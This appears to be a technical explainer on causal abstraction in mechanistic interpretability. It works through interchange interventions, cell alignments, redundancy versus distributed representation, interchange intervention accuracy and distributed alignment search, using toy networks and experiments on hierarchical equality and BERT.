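# Causal abstraction and concepts spread across many components of a neural network

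## Networks, causal variables and the question of location

Causal abstraction is a mathematical theory of when a simple causal model faithfully describes a more complicated system. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the internal workings of neural networks produce their outputs, use it to test claims such as "this network first checks whether two objects match, then acts on the answer". Such a claim assumes a variable (whether the objects match) and implies that something inside the network carries it. Often no single part does, because the value may lie in a pattern across many neurons, or several parts of the network may hold it at once. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks for these patterns across neurons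 by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment also used to train networks. When a variable is spread out in these ways, it is easy to confuse the question of where it is with the question of whether there is a single variable at all.

### Components and the residual stream

A neural network consists of simple units, or neurons, joined by connections. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, gives each unit a numerical activation and each connection a numerical weight. The influence of one unit on another is the sender's activation times the connection's weight. A unit typically adds up the influences that reach it and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. One common choice, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activations change with every input.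 A list of the neurons' activations is called an activation vector, a point in a space with one dimension per neuron.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one activation vector for each token position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out how these vectors change from layer to layer. Each layer has several attention heads and one multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block. An attention head moves information between positions. It computes how much weight one position should give to the others, takes a weighted mixture of what it finds there, and adds the result to the vector at the receiving position. An MLP block works on each position separately, sending the vector through a wide row of neurons and back. If one leaves out a rescaling step known as layer normalisation,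 the vector after layer ℓ is

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁) + MLPₗ(h′ₗ), where h′ₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁).

Here Attnₗ is the summed output of the attention heads in layer l. Each layer adds to the vector without overwriting it, so at any depth the vector equals the token's initial embedding plus the outputs of all the heads and MLP blocks so far.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. It describes the stream as a communication channel, because the stream does no processing itself and all layers affect one another through it. Whatever a component adds stays in the stream until a later component removes it. The attention heads in a layer work independently, and each uses a small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, in a stream that may have tens of thousands. Two heads can therefore write to separate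 subspaces and never interact. The stream also has no privileged basis, meaning that its individual coordinates have no special status. Rotating the stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would not change the model's behavior. The neurons inside an MLP block do have special status, because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately.

A component is any part of the network that an experimenter can change on its own: a neuron, an attention head, an MLP block or a whole layer. A site is the layer and token position, or the set of them, at which the experimenter changes activations.

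### Causal models and interchange interventions

A causal model consists of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that determines the variable's value from the values of other variables. In an intervention, the experimenter replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant and lets every other mechanism run as usual.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of shapes, each shape a triangle, a square or a pentagon. The correct output is True if both pairs match or if neither does, and False otherwise. An obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables, "the first pair is equal" and "the second pair is equal", and an output variable that compares them. For two pentagons followed by a triangle and a square, the intermediate values are True and False,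 so the output is False. If we then force "the first pair is equal" to False, even though the pentagons match, the output mechanism compares False with False and yields True.

A neural network fits the same definition. Its variables are its activations, and the mechanism of each neuron is the weighted sum and nonlinear function that produce its activation. Scientists also study weather, brains and economies at several levels of detail, but they can measure and disturb those systems only roughly. In a network, as Geiger and colleagues point out, they can do both "with perfect precision and accuracy". All the low-level causal facts are therefore available, but researchers still have to find out which simpler model, if any, fits them.

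The basic test is the interchange intervention, which many papers call activation patching. The experimenter runs the network on one input, the base, but replaces some activations with the values they take on a different input, the source. For example, the test can be applied to a small network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand for the equality task. Each shape enters as two numbers: [0.012, −0.301] for a pentagon, [−0.812, 0.456] for a square and [0.682, 0.333] for a triangle. The first hidden layer has eight neurons. Four of them hold the differences between the two shapes of the first pair, with separate neurons for positive and negative differences because ReLU discards negatives. The other four do the same for the second pair. If the shapes in a pair are equal, the four neurons for that pair are all zero.

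1. The base input is pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square. Two of the second-pair neurons stand at 1.494 and 0.123, the other two at zero. The output is False.
2. The source input is square, pentagon, triangle, triangle. All four second-pair neurons stand at zero.
3. The experimenter runs the base input again and puts the four zeros from the source in place of the second-pair values. The first-pair neurons keep their base values. The output becomes True.

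The matching exchange in the algorithm sets "the second pair is equal" to its source value, True, and leaves the first-pair variable at True. The algorithm then outputs True, which agrees with the network. Geiger and colleagues checked such exchanges across all 81 possible inputs, with one source and with two. The share of exchanges in which the outputs agree, called the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), was 100%. This result depends on having the right alignment, which is the matching of neurons to variables.

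### Distributed is not the same as redundant

Nobody designs the hidden neurons of a trained network, and they seldom match concepts one to one. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) contrast local representations, which give each entity its own unit, with distributed ones, in which each entity is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit helps to represent many entities. Smolensky proposed that in the mind, patterns over many units, rather than single units, carry the meanings of ordinary concepts. In *Symbolic functions from neural computation*, Smolensky (2012) separates the activation vector, which can represent something, from the neural basis, the set of axes that describes the vector neuron by neuron. The same vector can be hard to interpret along the neuron axes and easy to interpret along others.

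Why would one neuron take part in several concepts? A popular explanation is superposition: the network encodes more features than it has dimensions, so features have to share neurons. Barez and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis still open for large language models, and they cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which neurons came to respond to several concepts even though there were enough neurons to go round. A two-neuron network from the DAS paper shows how little it takes. The inputs p and q are each 0 or 1, and the output should be True only when both are 1. The hidden neurons compute

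H₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and H₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q,

and the output is True when H₁ + H₂ exceeds 1.8. The sum is 1.88 when both inputs are 1 and at most 1.28 otherwise, so the network is always right. It has two concepts and two neurons, and yet each neuron mixes both inputs, simply because the directions for p and q lie 20 degrees off the neuron axes.

Suppose an interchange intervention uses p = 0, q = 1 as the base and p = 1, q = 1 as the source. Exchanging p alone should make the output True. Exchanging H₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is too low, and exchanging H₂ gives −0.34 + 1.28 = 0.94, which is even lower. Exchanging both would transfer q as well as p, which makes no difference here but gives the wrong answer when the base has q = 0. Rotating the axes by 20 degrees, however, makes one coordinate exactly p and the other exactly q. Exchanging the p coordinate and rotating back gives 1.88,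 so the output is True. In 2023, Geiger and colleagues named this operation a distributed interchange intervention.

Being able to read a value off a neuron does not show that the neuron carries it. H₁ is 0.94 or 0.60 when p is 1, and 0 or −0.34 when p is 0, so an observer could always infer p from H₁. But exchanging H₁ does not have the effect that exchanging p should have. Barez and colleagues point out that probes, small classifiers trained to predict a property from activations, usually give no causal evidence by themselves. "Carries" therefore means that changing the carrier changes the network's behavior in the way the variable predicts. Without this requirement, nearly every value in a network would count as redundant, because so many neurons correlate with it.

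The two-neuron network is distributed but not redundant. It holds p once, as a single pattern across both neurons, and swapping that pattern determines the output. If two neurons instead each held only p, and either one were enough to produce the output, p would be redundant but not distributed, because each neuron would carry the full value by itself. Hinton and his co-authors had in mind representations spread within a group of units. They described these as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale", with different modules for different kinds of content and patterns inside each module.

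In transformers, it is harder to tell where one carrier ends and the next begins. A value that an attention head writes at layer 5 is normally still in the residual stream at layer 6, but this is a single carrier, so changing the value at layer 5 also changes it at layer 6. Carriers are redundant only if they reach the output by separate routes. For instance, once a head has copied the value to another token position, a later change at the original position leaves the copy intact. Some redundant carriers act all the time, while others act only after an experimenter removes another carrier.

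### Three claims about where a variable is

People who say that a network "has" a concept may mean any of three things, which differ in strength.

The *localist claim* is that one component carries the concept, or that a set of components carries it and no other variable of the simple model. The hand-built equality network satisfies this claim because its four first-pair neurons carry "the first pair is equal" and play no part in the other intermediate variable. The sizes of the differences vary with the shapes, but the answer depends only on whether all four are zero.

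The *single-subspace claim* is that one subspace of one activation vector carries the concept. A subspace is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional analogue through the origin, at any angle to the neuron axes. A group of neurons in one layer corresponds to a subspace aligned with those axes, so the claim also holds for the equality network. In the two-neuron network, the single-subspace claim holds because a line carries p, but the localist claim fails because neither neuron carries p and the pair also carries q.

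The *single-variable claim* is that one high-level variable, wherever the network realizes it, predicts what happens when an experimenter changes all its carriers together. This claim holds but the single-subspace claim fails if the two-neuron network has a second hidden pair at another token position, with the same formulas for H₁ and H₂, and the output is True when either pair's sum exceeds 1.8. If the base is p = 1, q = 1 and the source is p = 0, q = 1, exchanging p should change the output to False. Exchanging the p coordinate at one position lowers that sum to 0.60, but the other sum stays at 1.88 and the output remains True. No other choice of subspace at one position would help, because the unchanged position alone keeps the output True. Exchanging the p coordinate at both positions lowers both sums to 0.60, and the output is False, as the model predicts. The prediction also holds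 for every other base and source, since the double exchange leaves the hidden neurons exactly as they would be on an input with the source's p and the base's q. The localist claim still fails because each neuron is a mixture of p and q.

It is rarely clear which of these claims a real finding supports. Arditi and colleagues found a direction in the residual stream that steers a language model towards or away from refusing requests. Barez and colleagues caution that this direction may not be the only representation of refusal, or a complete one, since the model may encode refusal across several layers and components. If further carriers are found, the doubled network suggests that they could still be one variable stored in several places. But the doubled network's two carriers hold the same value on every input by construction, which is not guaranteed in a trained network. Even in the doubled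 network, changing only one carrier can make p 0 at one position and 1 at the other, a state that a model with a single p cannot represent. It therefore remains to be settled whether redundancy refutes the localist, the single-subspace or the single-variable claim.

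## How causal abstraction assigns many components to one variable

Deciding whether redundancy refutes any of these claims requires an exact account of what it means for several neurons to represent one variable. Causal abstraction gives a general condition for two causal models to be consistent descriptions of the same system. An alignment specifies which neurons represent which variable.

### When two causal models agree

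Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) begin *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* with the example of total cholesterol, which medical researchers once mistakenly treated as a cause of heart disease. Some diet experiments found that raising it increased the disease, and others found the opposite. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which harms the heart, and HDL, which protects it, so two diets can raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects. A causal model that contains only the total therefore cannot predict how a diet will affect heart disease.

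Rubenstein and colleagues define an *exact transformation* to exclude such cases. It relates a detailed model L to a simpler model H through two maps. The map τ translates states of L into states of H, and the map ω translates interventions on L into interventions on H. In the version that Geiger and colleagues use for neural networks, where nothing is random, H is an exact transformation of L if

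τ(Solve(L_I)) = Solve(H_ω(I))

for every intervention I that ω translates. Solve(L_I) is the complete list of values that the variables of L take after the intervention I. The equation compares two routes to a high-level state. On the left, the experimenter intervenes on the detailed model, lets it run and translates the result. On the right, the experimenter translates the intervention and runs the simpler model. The two routes must always end in the same state, which mathematicians express by saying that the diagram commutes. The original definition has the same form, with probability distributions in place of single states.

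The map ω must also preserve order. If one low-level intervention extends another by fixing further variables, its translation must extend the other's translation. ω would violate this condition if fixing X₂ translated into setting a high-level variable to 1, but also fixing X₁ translated into setting that same variable to 0. Adding to an intervention in the low-level model would then mean reversing one in the high-level model.

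*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) shows that an exact transformation can relate models that have little to do with each other. In one model, X₂ copies X₁, while in a second, X₁ and X₂ each follow their own outside input. Suppose the only permitted interventions are setting X₁ in the first model and setting both variables to the same value in the second. Each model is then an exact transformation of the other, although neither is a higher-level description of the other. This is possible because the intervention map ω pairs "set X₁ to 1" with "set both to 1", while the state map τ leaves every state unchanged.

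Beckers and Halpern therefore derive ω from τ. Under their rule, a low-level intervention corresponds to a high-level one only if τ maps the states it allows onto exactly the states the high-level one allows. In their example, 99 voters in an election are split into three groups of 33, and the high-level model records only each group's total of yes votes. Setting all 33 votes in a group fixes its total, so this corresponds to a high-level intervention. Setting a single vote to yes leaves the total anywhere between 1 and 33. This is a valid low-level intervention, but it has no high-level counterpart, because a high-level intervention either fixes the total at one number or leaves it free to range from 0 to 33.

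Rubenstein and colleagues had found the same limit. They proved that, under certain conditions, a model of group averages is an exact transformation of a model of the individual variables. They allowed only interventions that set a whole group at once, and warned that the transformation would not be exact if they allowed others as well.

### Alignments and cells

An alignment, as Geiger and colleagues define it, has two parts:

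- A partition of the low-level variables. Each high-level variable receives a non-empty set of them, its *cell*, and no low-level variable belongs to two cells. Whatever remains goes into an extra cell, written ⊥, which the high-level model ignores.
- A map for each high-level variable, from states of its cell to values of the variable. Every value must have at least one state that maps to it, but some states may have no value. A map with such gaps is called partial.

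These maps determine both τ and ω. The high-level model is a *constructive abstraction* of the network under the alignment if it is an exact transformation under these τ and ω. The term comes from Beckers and Halpern. Their definition already had cells but required total maps, which assign a value to every state.

In the hand-built equality network, the four first-pair neurons form the cell of "the first pair is equal", and the four second-pair neurons form the cell of "the second pair is equal". The two neurons for each shape form the cell of one input variable. The two output neurons form the cell of the output variable, whose value is True when the neuron for True has the higher activation. All later hidden neurons go into ⊥. The single variable "the first pair is equal" therefore has four neurons, and none of them has to hold its value alone.

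The definition does not limit the size of a cell or require its members to lie in one layer. Geiger and colleagues use this freedom in modeling bubble sort, an algorithm that repeatedly passes through a list and swaps neighbors that are in the wrong order. Their detailed model has a row of variables for the list after each pass. They simplify it by putting the first position of every row after the input into one cell, the second position into another, and so on. Each cell then has infinitely many members, one for each pass. Its map takes the sequence of numbers at a position to the number on which that position finally settles. A position may hold different numbers in early rows, so the members of a cell need not agree even when the model runs normally.

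In a transformer, one cell could therefore consist of heads at layers 5, 9 and 12, or of MLP neurons at several token positions. The single-variable claim from the previous section is about a cell of this kind, and the definition allows the claim to hold even when there are copies in separate places.

The cells cannot overlap, however. Beckers and Halpern describe a falling object whose detailed model contains velocity, height and mass, while the high-level model contains kinetic and potential energy. Both energies depend on mass, so no partition can give each energy its own cell. The two-neuron network has the same problem, because p and q share both neurons. In that case, the problem can be solved by first rotating the activations and then forming the cells from the new coordinates.

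### Marginalization, variable merge and value merge

Geiger and colleagues prove that every alignment is a sequence of three simpler operations. Applied to the equality network, they work as follows.

1. *Marginalization* removes the variables in ⊥, here the later hidden neurons, and connects what fed into them directly to what they fed. The output then depends directly on the eight neurons of the first hidden layer.
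2. *Variable merge* turns each cell into one variable. The new first-pair variable has a list of four numbers as its value, so it still contains everything that the four neurons contained.
3. *Value merge* groups those lists. Four zeros become True, and the other lists that occur become False.

The first two operations, dropping variables and merging them, give a coarser but still true description. Rubenstein and colleagues proved that one can drop variables from an acyclic model without error as long as nobody intervenes on them. Merging variables loses no information about their states, although the merged model can no longer represent a change to only one member of a cell. Value merge is riskier because it treats different states as the same, while the rest of the network may respond to them differently.

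Geiger and colleagues illustrate the three operations with an example that also shows the risk. A small network receives two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂, and outputs the larger. Its three hidden neurons compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and x₁ + x₂, and the output is half their sum. Geiger and colleagues marginalize the third neuron and merge the other two into one variable, whose value is a pair of numbers. They then merge these pairs into two values, 1 if x₁ is at least as large as x₂ and 0 otherwise. The simplified model outputs x₁ in the first case and x₂ in the second.

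This simplified model gives the right output for every input, but it does not predict the result of every intervention. If the base inputs are 3 and 1 and the source inputs are 7 and 2, the pair from the source is (5, 0). Putting that pair into the base run gives half of 5 + 0 + 4, which is 4.5. In the simplified model the variable is 1 in both runs, so exchanging it leaves the output at 3. The value merge discards the size of the difference, which the network still uses. Total cholesterol fails as a variable in the same way, because it merges states that have different effects on the heart. The equality network passes because its output depends only on whether the four neurons are all zero.

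### Whole cells, and only states that inputs produce

One of the two clauses in the theory that matter most for redundancy is that ω covers only interventions on full cells. If an experimenter changes only one of the four first-pair neurons, or any neuron in ⊥, the alignment does not map this to a change in any high-level variable.

The second is that, in an analysis by interchange interventions, the maps cover only states that some input produces. The researcher chooses the cells and decides how inputs to the network correspond to inputs to the high-level model. The rest of each map then follows from running the two side by side:

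1. Run the network on an input and record the state of the cell.
2. Run the high-level model on the corresponding input and record the value of the variable.
3. Assign that value to that state. A state that never occurs on any input receives no value.

In the equality network, the first pair can contain nine combinations of shapes. The three equal combinations all leave the four neurons at zero, and the six unequal ones each produce a different list of numbers. The map is therefore defined on seven states, and it assigns True to the all-zero state and False to the other six. Under this alignment, any other list, such as (0.1, 0, 0, 0), has no assigned value.

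The procedure fails if two inputs leave a cell in the same state but the high-level model gives the variable different values for them. In that case, no map exists from the cell's states to the variable's values, so the network does not fit the model with that choice of cells.

Lorenz and Tull (2026) distinguish two standards in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*. A constructive abstraction must hold for every state to which one might set a cell. An *interchange abstraction* is weaker, because it must hold only for states that the low-level model itself produces. They introduce it because researchers often cannot check arbitrary states in practice. Their definition permits several source inputs at once, but each high-level variable takes its value from only one, so all members of its cell take their values from that same input. Interchange interventions on a network therefore do not test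 states in which members of a cell hold values that no single input would give them together.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

Trained networks rarely fit a simple model perfectly, so researchers need a measure of how close the fit is. Geiger and colleagues build one from three choices: a score for how similar two high-level states are, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic that summarizes the scores. For interchange intervention accuracy, the score is 1 if the outputs agree and 0 if they do not, and the statistic is the average:

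IIA(H, L, (Π, π)) = E_{i∼P} [ 1{ Out(τ(Solve(L_i))) = Out(Solve(H_ω(i))) } ].

Here Π is the partition into cells, π is the family of maps, and P is the distribution from which the researcher draws an intervention i. The function Out keeps only the output variable of a high-level state. The indicator 1{…} equals 1 when the equation inside it holds and 0 otherwise, and E takes the average.

The equality network scored 100% on 6,561 base-source pairs for each intermediate variable, and on 531,441 combinations in which both variables change at once, each from its own source.

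A score below 100% is harder to interpret. IIA compares only outputs, whereas an exact transformation requires all high-level variables to agree. The score also depends on the distribution P. If the base and the source are always the same input, the exchange changes nothing, and IIA equals the network's ordinary accuracy. Including more of these easy cases in P raises the score. Because IIA is an average, it can also hide a failure confined to one kind of intervention. For this reason, Beckers and co-authors take the largest error over all interventions instead, in later work that Geiger and colleagues cite.

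### Two copies and an OR

The smallest network with a redundant variable has one input X, which is 0 or 1, and two hidden neurons that both copy it:

A = X, B = X, output = A OR B.

The high-level model has one intermediate variable V, with V = X and output = V. Four interchange interventions are enough to decide which neurons to put in the cell of V, because there are two possible base inputs and two possible source inputs.

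| Base X | Source X | Output the model predicts | Output after exchanging A | Output after exchanging A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With A alone in the cell, the IIA is 75% because, as in the doubled network, the unchanged copy keeps the output at 1 when the base is 1 and the source is 0. Aligning V with B alone gives 75% for the same reason. With both A and B in the cell, the IIA is 100%.

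If the cell contains only A, then B belongs to ⊥ and marginalization removes it. The output of the remaining network is A OR X, so the input can affect the output without going through A, whereas in the high-level model it can do so only through V. A carries the value of X and affects the output, but it is not the only component that does. A network with ten copies would behave the same way, and any cell that left out at least one of them would score 75%.

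The two possible inputs determine the map for the joint cell. When X is 0, the state of (A, B) is (0, 0), which maps to V = 0, and when X is 1, the state is (1, 1), which maps to V = 1. No input produces (0, 1) or (1, 0), so the map assigns no value of V to either state.

Suppose that an experimenter ablates A, which means disabling it, here by setting it to 0. If X is 1, the state becomes (0, 1) and the output stays at 1. This result is evidence against A as the sole carrier of V, but it does not test whether A and B carry V together, so it does not rule out V as a real variable of the network. The joint alignment does not imply that ablating A alone would change the output. The experimenter changed only part of a cell, so ω does not translate the ablation into any change of V, and the resulting state has no value to compare with a prediction.

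A test of the joint alignment must change both neurons. If X is 1 and the experimenter sets A and B to 0, the alignment predicts an output of 0. An output of 1 would refute the alignment and suggest a third copy of X somewhere. Setting both neurons to 0 has the same effect here as an interchange intervention with X = 0 as the source, but only because both neurons happen to be 0 when X is 0. Many ablations instead replace each neuron's activation with its average, which is 0.5 over the two inputs. No input produces (0.5, 0.5), so the map would give that pair no value, even though the ablation changes both neurons in the cell.

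Causal abstraction can still describe the ablation of A, but with a different high-level model. Geiger and colleagues represent ablations with three variables: the input, the output and a switch that records whether the ablation has taken place. In this model of A, turning on the switch would correctly leave the output unchanged, but no variable represents the value that A held. Geiger and colleagues write that ablation studies "do not characterize how that concept is used".

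The rules of Beckers and Halpern allow us to fill the gap in the map by letting V be 1 whenever at least one of the neurons is 1, so that (0, 1) and (1, 0) both mean V = 1. The map then covers every setting of the neurons, and the high-level model is still a constructive abstraction of the network. Setting A to 0 leaves V free to be 0 or 1, depending on B, so it corresponds to not intervening on V. This agrees with the ablation, which had no effect. Setting A to 1 corresponds to setting V to 1, and the output is then 1 whatever X is. A single variable can therefore account even for the mixed settings here, but only because the map uses the same OR that the network uses to combine its copies. Whether an account of a trained network has to cover mixed settings is a separate dispute.

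The 100% in the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because A and B are the whole hidden layer, and exchanging a whole hidden layer always gives the output for the source. Since V alone determines the output in the high-level model, any network that solves the task would pass. A more demanding test includes a variable that the exchange should not change. Suppose the network has a second input W, a third hidden neuron C that copies W, and the output (A OR B) AND C. The high-level output is now V AND W, where V = X as before, and exchanging V should leave W at its base value. The four combinations of X and W give sixteen pairs of a base and a source.

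- With only A in the cell, the IIA is 87.5%. The exchange fails when the base has X = 1 and W = 1 and the source has X = 0.
- With A and B, it is 100%.
- With A, B and C, it is 75%, because the exchange brings over the source's W together with its X.

The score now falls when the cell is too large, as well as when it is too small. The score for A alone has risen from 75% to 87.5%, although the two copies work exactly as before. This is because the output is now 0 whenever W is 0 in the base, so the values of A and B no longer affect the output in half of the pairs.

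## Distributed interchange interventions and distributed alignment search

Cells of whole neurons are too coarse when two variables share the same neurons. In the two-neuron conjunction network, the output is True only when p and q are both 1, and each hidden neuron depends on both inputs. The four possible inputs give sixteen pairs of a base and a source, so we can score every possible cell for p on all of them:

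- With H₁ alone in the cell, the IIA is 93.75%.
- With H₂ alone, it is 68.75%.
- With both neurons, it is 75%, because the exchange brings over the source's q together with its p.

No cell reaches 100%, even though p and q separate perfectly along other axes. The score for H₁ is high because the exchange fails for only one pair, with base p = 0, q = 1 and source p = 1, q = 1. An experimenter who tried only a few pairs could miss this failure and wrongly conclude that H₁ carries p.

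Geiger and colleagues call an alignment localist if it gives each variable its own group of neurons. Lorenz and Tull likewise distinguish "local" abstractions, which assign disjoint parts of the network to different variables, from "distributed" ones, which do not. Testing a distributed alignment requires an intervention that changes one variable without changing another that uses the same neurons.

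### Rotate, exchange, rotate back

The distributed interchange intervention does this by changing the axes before the exchange. Consider again the pair on which H₁ fails. The network's output is True when O = H₁ + H₂ − 1.8 is positive. The base gives the hidden vector (−0.34, 0.94), and the source gives (0.60, 1.28). The high-level model predicts True, but exchanging H₁ gives O = −0.26, which is False. The distributed intervention takes three steps:

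1. Rotate both vectors by −20 degrees. The new coordinates are Y₁ = 0.94H₁ + 0.34H₂ and Y₂ = −0.34H₁ + 0.94H₂. The base becomes (0, 1) and the source becomes (1, 1).
2. Replace the base's Y₁ with the source's. The base vector is now (1, 1).
3. Rotate the result back by 20 degrees. The hidden vector is (0.60, 1.28), and O = 0.60 + 1.28 − 1.8 = 0.08, which is True.

The same steps give the predicted output for all sixteen pairs, because the network's first layer rotates its input by 20 degrees and the first step undoes that rotation.

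After the exchange, H₁ equals 0.94 times the source's p minus 0.34 times the base's q. Both neurons change and both still depend on the base's q, whereas an ordinary interchange intervention would fix H₁ at a constant value. Geiger and colleagues therefore classify this as a soft intervention, which changes a neuron's mechanism but leaves the neuron dependent on its inputs.

In general, let h_b be the activation vector at some site on the base input, and let h₁, …, h_k be the vectors at that site on k source inputs. An orthogonal matrix R rotates the space, and the researcher divides the rotated space into perpendicular subspaces Y₀, Y₁, …, Y_k, one for each variable and one, Y₀, for everything else. The projection P_j keeps the coordinates in Y_j and sets the others to zero. The vector after the intervention is

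h* = R⁻¹( P₀Rh_b + P₁Rh₁ + … + P_kRh_k ).

The base supplies the coordinates in Y₀, and each source supplies those of its own variable. For a single source h_s, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HyperDAS*, use a shorter form,

h* = h_b + QᵀQ(h_s − h_b),

where the rows of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the exchanged subspace. The intervention takes the difference between source and base, keeps the part that lies in the subspace, and adds it to the base. If the subspace follows the neuron axes, this is an ordinary interchange intervention on neurons. If the subspace is the whole space, it is whole-state patching, which replaces the entire activation vector.

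A rotation loses no information, so the network in rotated coordinates is the same network with different variables. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues therefore treat the procedure as translating into new variables, exchanging their values, and translating back. The definitions of cells and constructive abstraction apply as before, except that a cell contains rotated coordinates. Their definition allows any reversible translation, including non-linear ones, which raise additional problems.

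### Learning the rotation

We know the right angle in the conjunction network because we know the weights, but in a trained network the researcher has to find the rotation. Searching through groups of neurons is already slow, since there are about 600 million ways to choose 16 neurons out of 32. There are infinitely many possible rotations, but a small turn of the axes changes the network's output only slightly, so the researcher can use gradient descent to search for the right one.

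The pair from the worked example shows how this happens. If the experimenter exchanges the coordinate along an axis at 0 degrees, which is H₁ itself, O is −0.26. At 10 degrees it is −0.06, and at 20 degrees it is 0.08. Turning the axis to 30 degrees raises O to 0.14, but gives the wrong output for a different pair. With p = 1, q = 1 as the base and p = 1, q = 0 as the source, exchanging p should leave the output True, but O falls to −0.16. The search must therefore fit many pairs at once. Even then, every angle from about 14 to 23 degrees gives the right output for all sixteen pairs, and only 20 degrees isolates p exactly. For the first pair, the 0.14 at 30 degrees is also larger than the 0.08 that results from replacing the whole hidden vector. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) analyzes this kind of excess for learned subspaces in general.

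Distributed alignment search (DAS) applies this idea to an orthogonal matrix of any size:

1. The researcher chooses a high-level model, a site in the network, and a number of dimensions for each variable.
2. A program draws a base input and one or more source inputs. It exchanges the variables in the high-level model and records the resulting output as the target.
3. The program runs the network on the same inputs, performs the distributed interchange intervention with the current R, and lets the later layers run.
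4. It compares the network's output with the target and adjusts R to reduce the difference. The network's weights and the high-level model stay frozen.
5. After many repetitions, the researcher measures the IIA, preferably on new pairs.

The quantity that training reduces is

Loss(R) = Σ CE( N_R(b, s₁, …, s_k), H(b, s₁, …, s_k) ).

N_R is the network's output after the distributed intervention, H is the high-level model's output after the matching exchange, and the sum runs over the bases and sources. CE is the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the network assigns less probability to the target.

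The target output is often the wrong answer to the base input. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, gives the example of a carry variable in addition. The base is 17 + 25, where the carry is 1, and the source is 30 + 47, where it is 0. With the source's carry, the high-level model outputs 32 instead of 42. DAS therefore looks for a subspace where substituting the source's values makes the network output 32 too. A probe, by contrast, would score well on any activations correlated with the carry.

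An orthogonal matrix can rotate or reflect the axes but cannot stretch them. Laird (2024) points out in *Distributed Alignment Search* that by using one, DAS assumes that each variable occupies a linear subspace and that different variables occupy perpendicular subspaces. The conjunction network meets both conditions by design. Geiger and colleagues expect an orthogonal matrix to fit imperfectly if a trained network stores a variable along a curved surface.

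### The first experiments

Geiger and colleagues first tested DAS on hierarchical equality, using trained networks rather than the hand-built one. Each network had three hidden layers of 16 or 32 neurons and received a random vector for each object. After training on 1.92 million examples, the networks made no errors, even on vectors they had not seen.

They compared three high-level models that all solve the task perfectly. One has a variable for each of the two equality relations. Another has only a variable for whether the first pair is equal, and compares the second pair in its final step. The third has only a variable for the identity of the first object, and leaves all comparisons to the final step. For each model, they trained the rotation on 640,000 examples.

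They also scored two localist baselines. One was a brute-force search through windows of adjacent neurons, and the other replaced the learned rotation with the nearest alignment along the neuron axes. The best scores in the first hidden layer were as follows.

| High-level model | DAS | Best window of neurons | Nearest localist alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equality relations | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
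| Equality of the first pair only | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

Chance is about 0.50. For the model with both relations, the nearest localist alignment scored 0.73 and the best window scored 0.60, so the brute-force search missed better groups of neurons. The gap between 0.60 and 1.00 is therefore partly due to the limited search, and the results don't rule out a group of neurons that would score above 0.73.

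The DAS scores are the best of three runs on the examples used to train the rotation, which probably inflates them somewhat. But the same procedure scored only 0.52 for the identity of the first object, so DAS could not fit just any hypothesis to these networks.

The number of dimensions also mattered. In the network with 16 neurons per layer, one dimension per relation gave 0.88, two gave 0.97 and eight gave 1.00. At eight, the two subspaces together fill the whole layer.

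The fit disappeared deeper in the network. For the model with both relations, the best score was 0.67 in the second layer and 0.53 in the third. A likely reason is that the network has combined the relations into its answer by the third layer. If a layer holds only the answer, an exchange there can produce only the base's answer or the source's. Either answer matches the prediction for a single exchanged relation half of the time when equal and unequal pairs are equally common.

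A perfect score does not establish what the subspace contains. The subspace for "the first pair is equal" might hold the two objects, because exchanging both objects also exchanges the relation between them. To check, Geiger and colleagues froze the learned rotation and trained a second one inside that subspace to look for the identity of the first object. The second rotation scored about 0.50, which suggests that the network had kept the relation but not the objects.

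The same check had the opposite result in BERT, an early transformer language model with 12 layers and 768-dimensional activation vectors. Geiger and colleagues trained it further on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, until it always judged correctly whether the first sentence entails the second. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car", because a taxi is a car. Negation reverses the direction, so the fact that people are not playing sitars does not entail that they are not playing instruments.

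The high-level model has one variable for whether the sentences contain a negation and another for whether the first word entails the second. The interventions targeted the vector of a special token that BERT uses for classification. In layer 9, with 256 dimensions for each variable, the IIA was 1.00. In layer 7, it was at most 0.67, and the nearest localist alignment scored 0.51.

But when they searched inside the entailment subspace for the identity of a word, they found it with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98. They concluded that the subspace held a "data structure" of two word identities. So BERT may not have computed the entailment relation yet, since later layers could still compare the words. In the terms of the previous section, the high-level variable is a value merge that groups many word pairs under two values. The merge predicts the output correctly, but a more detailed model also fits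 the subspace.

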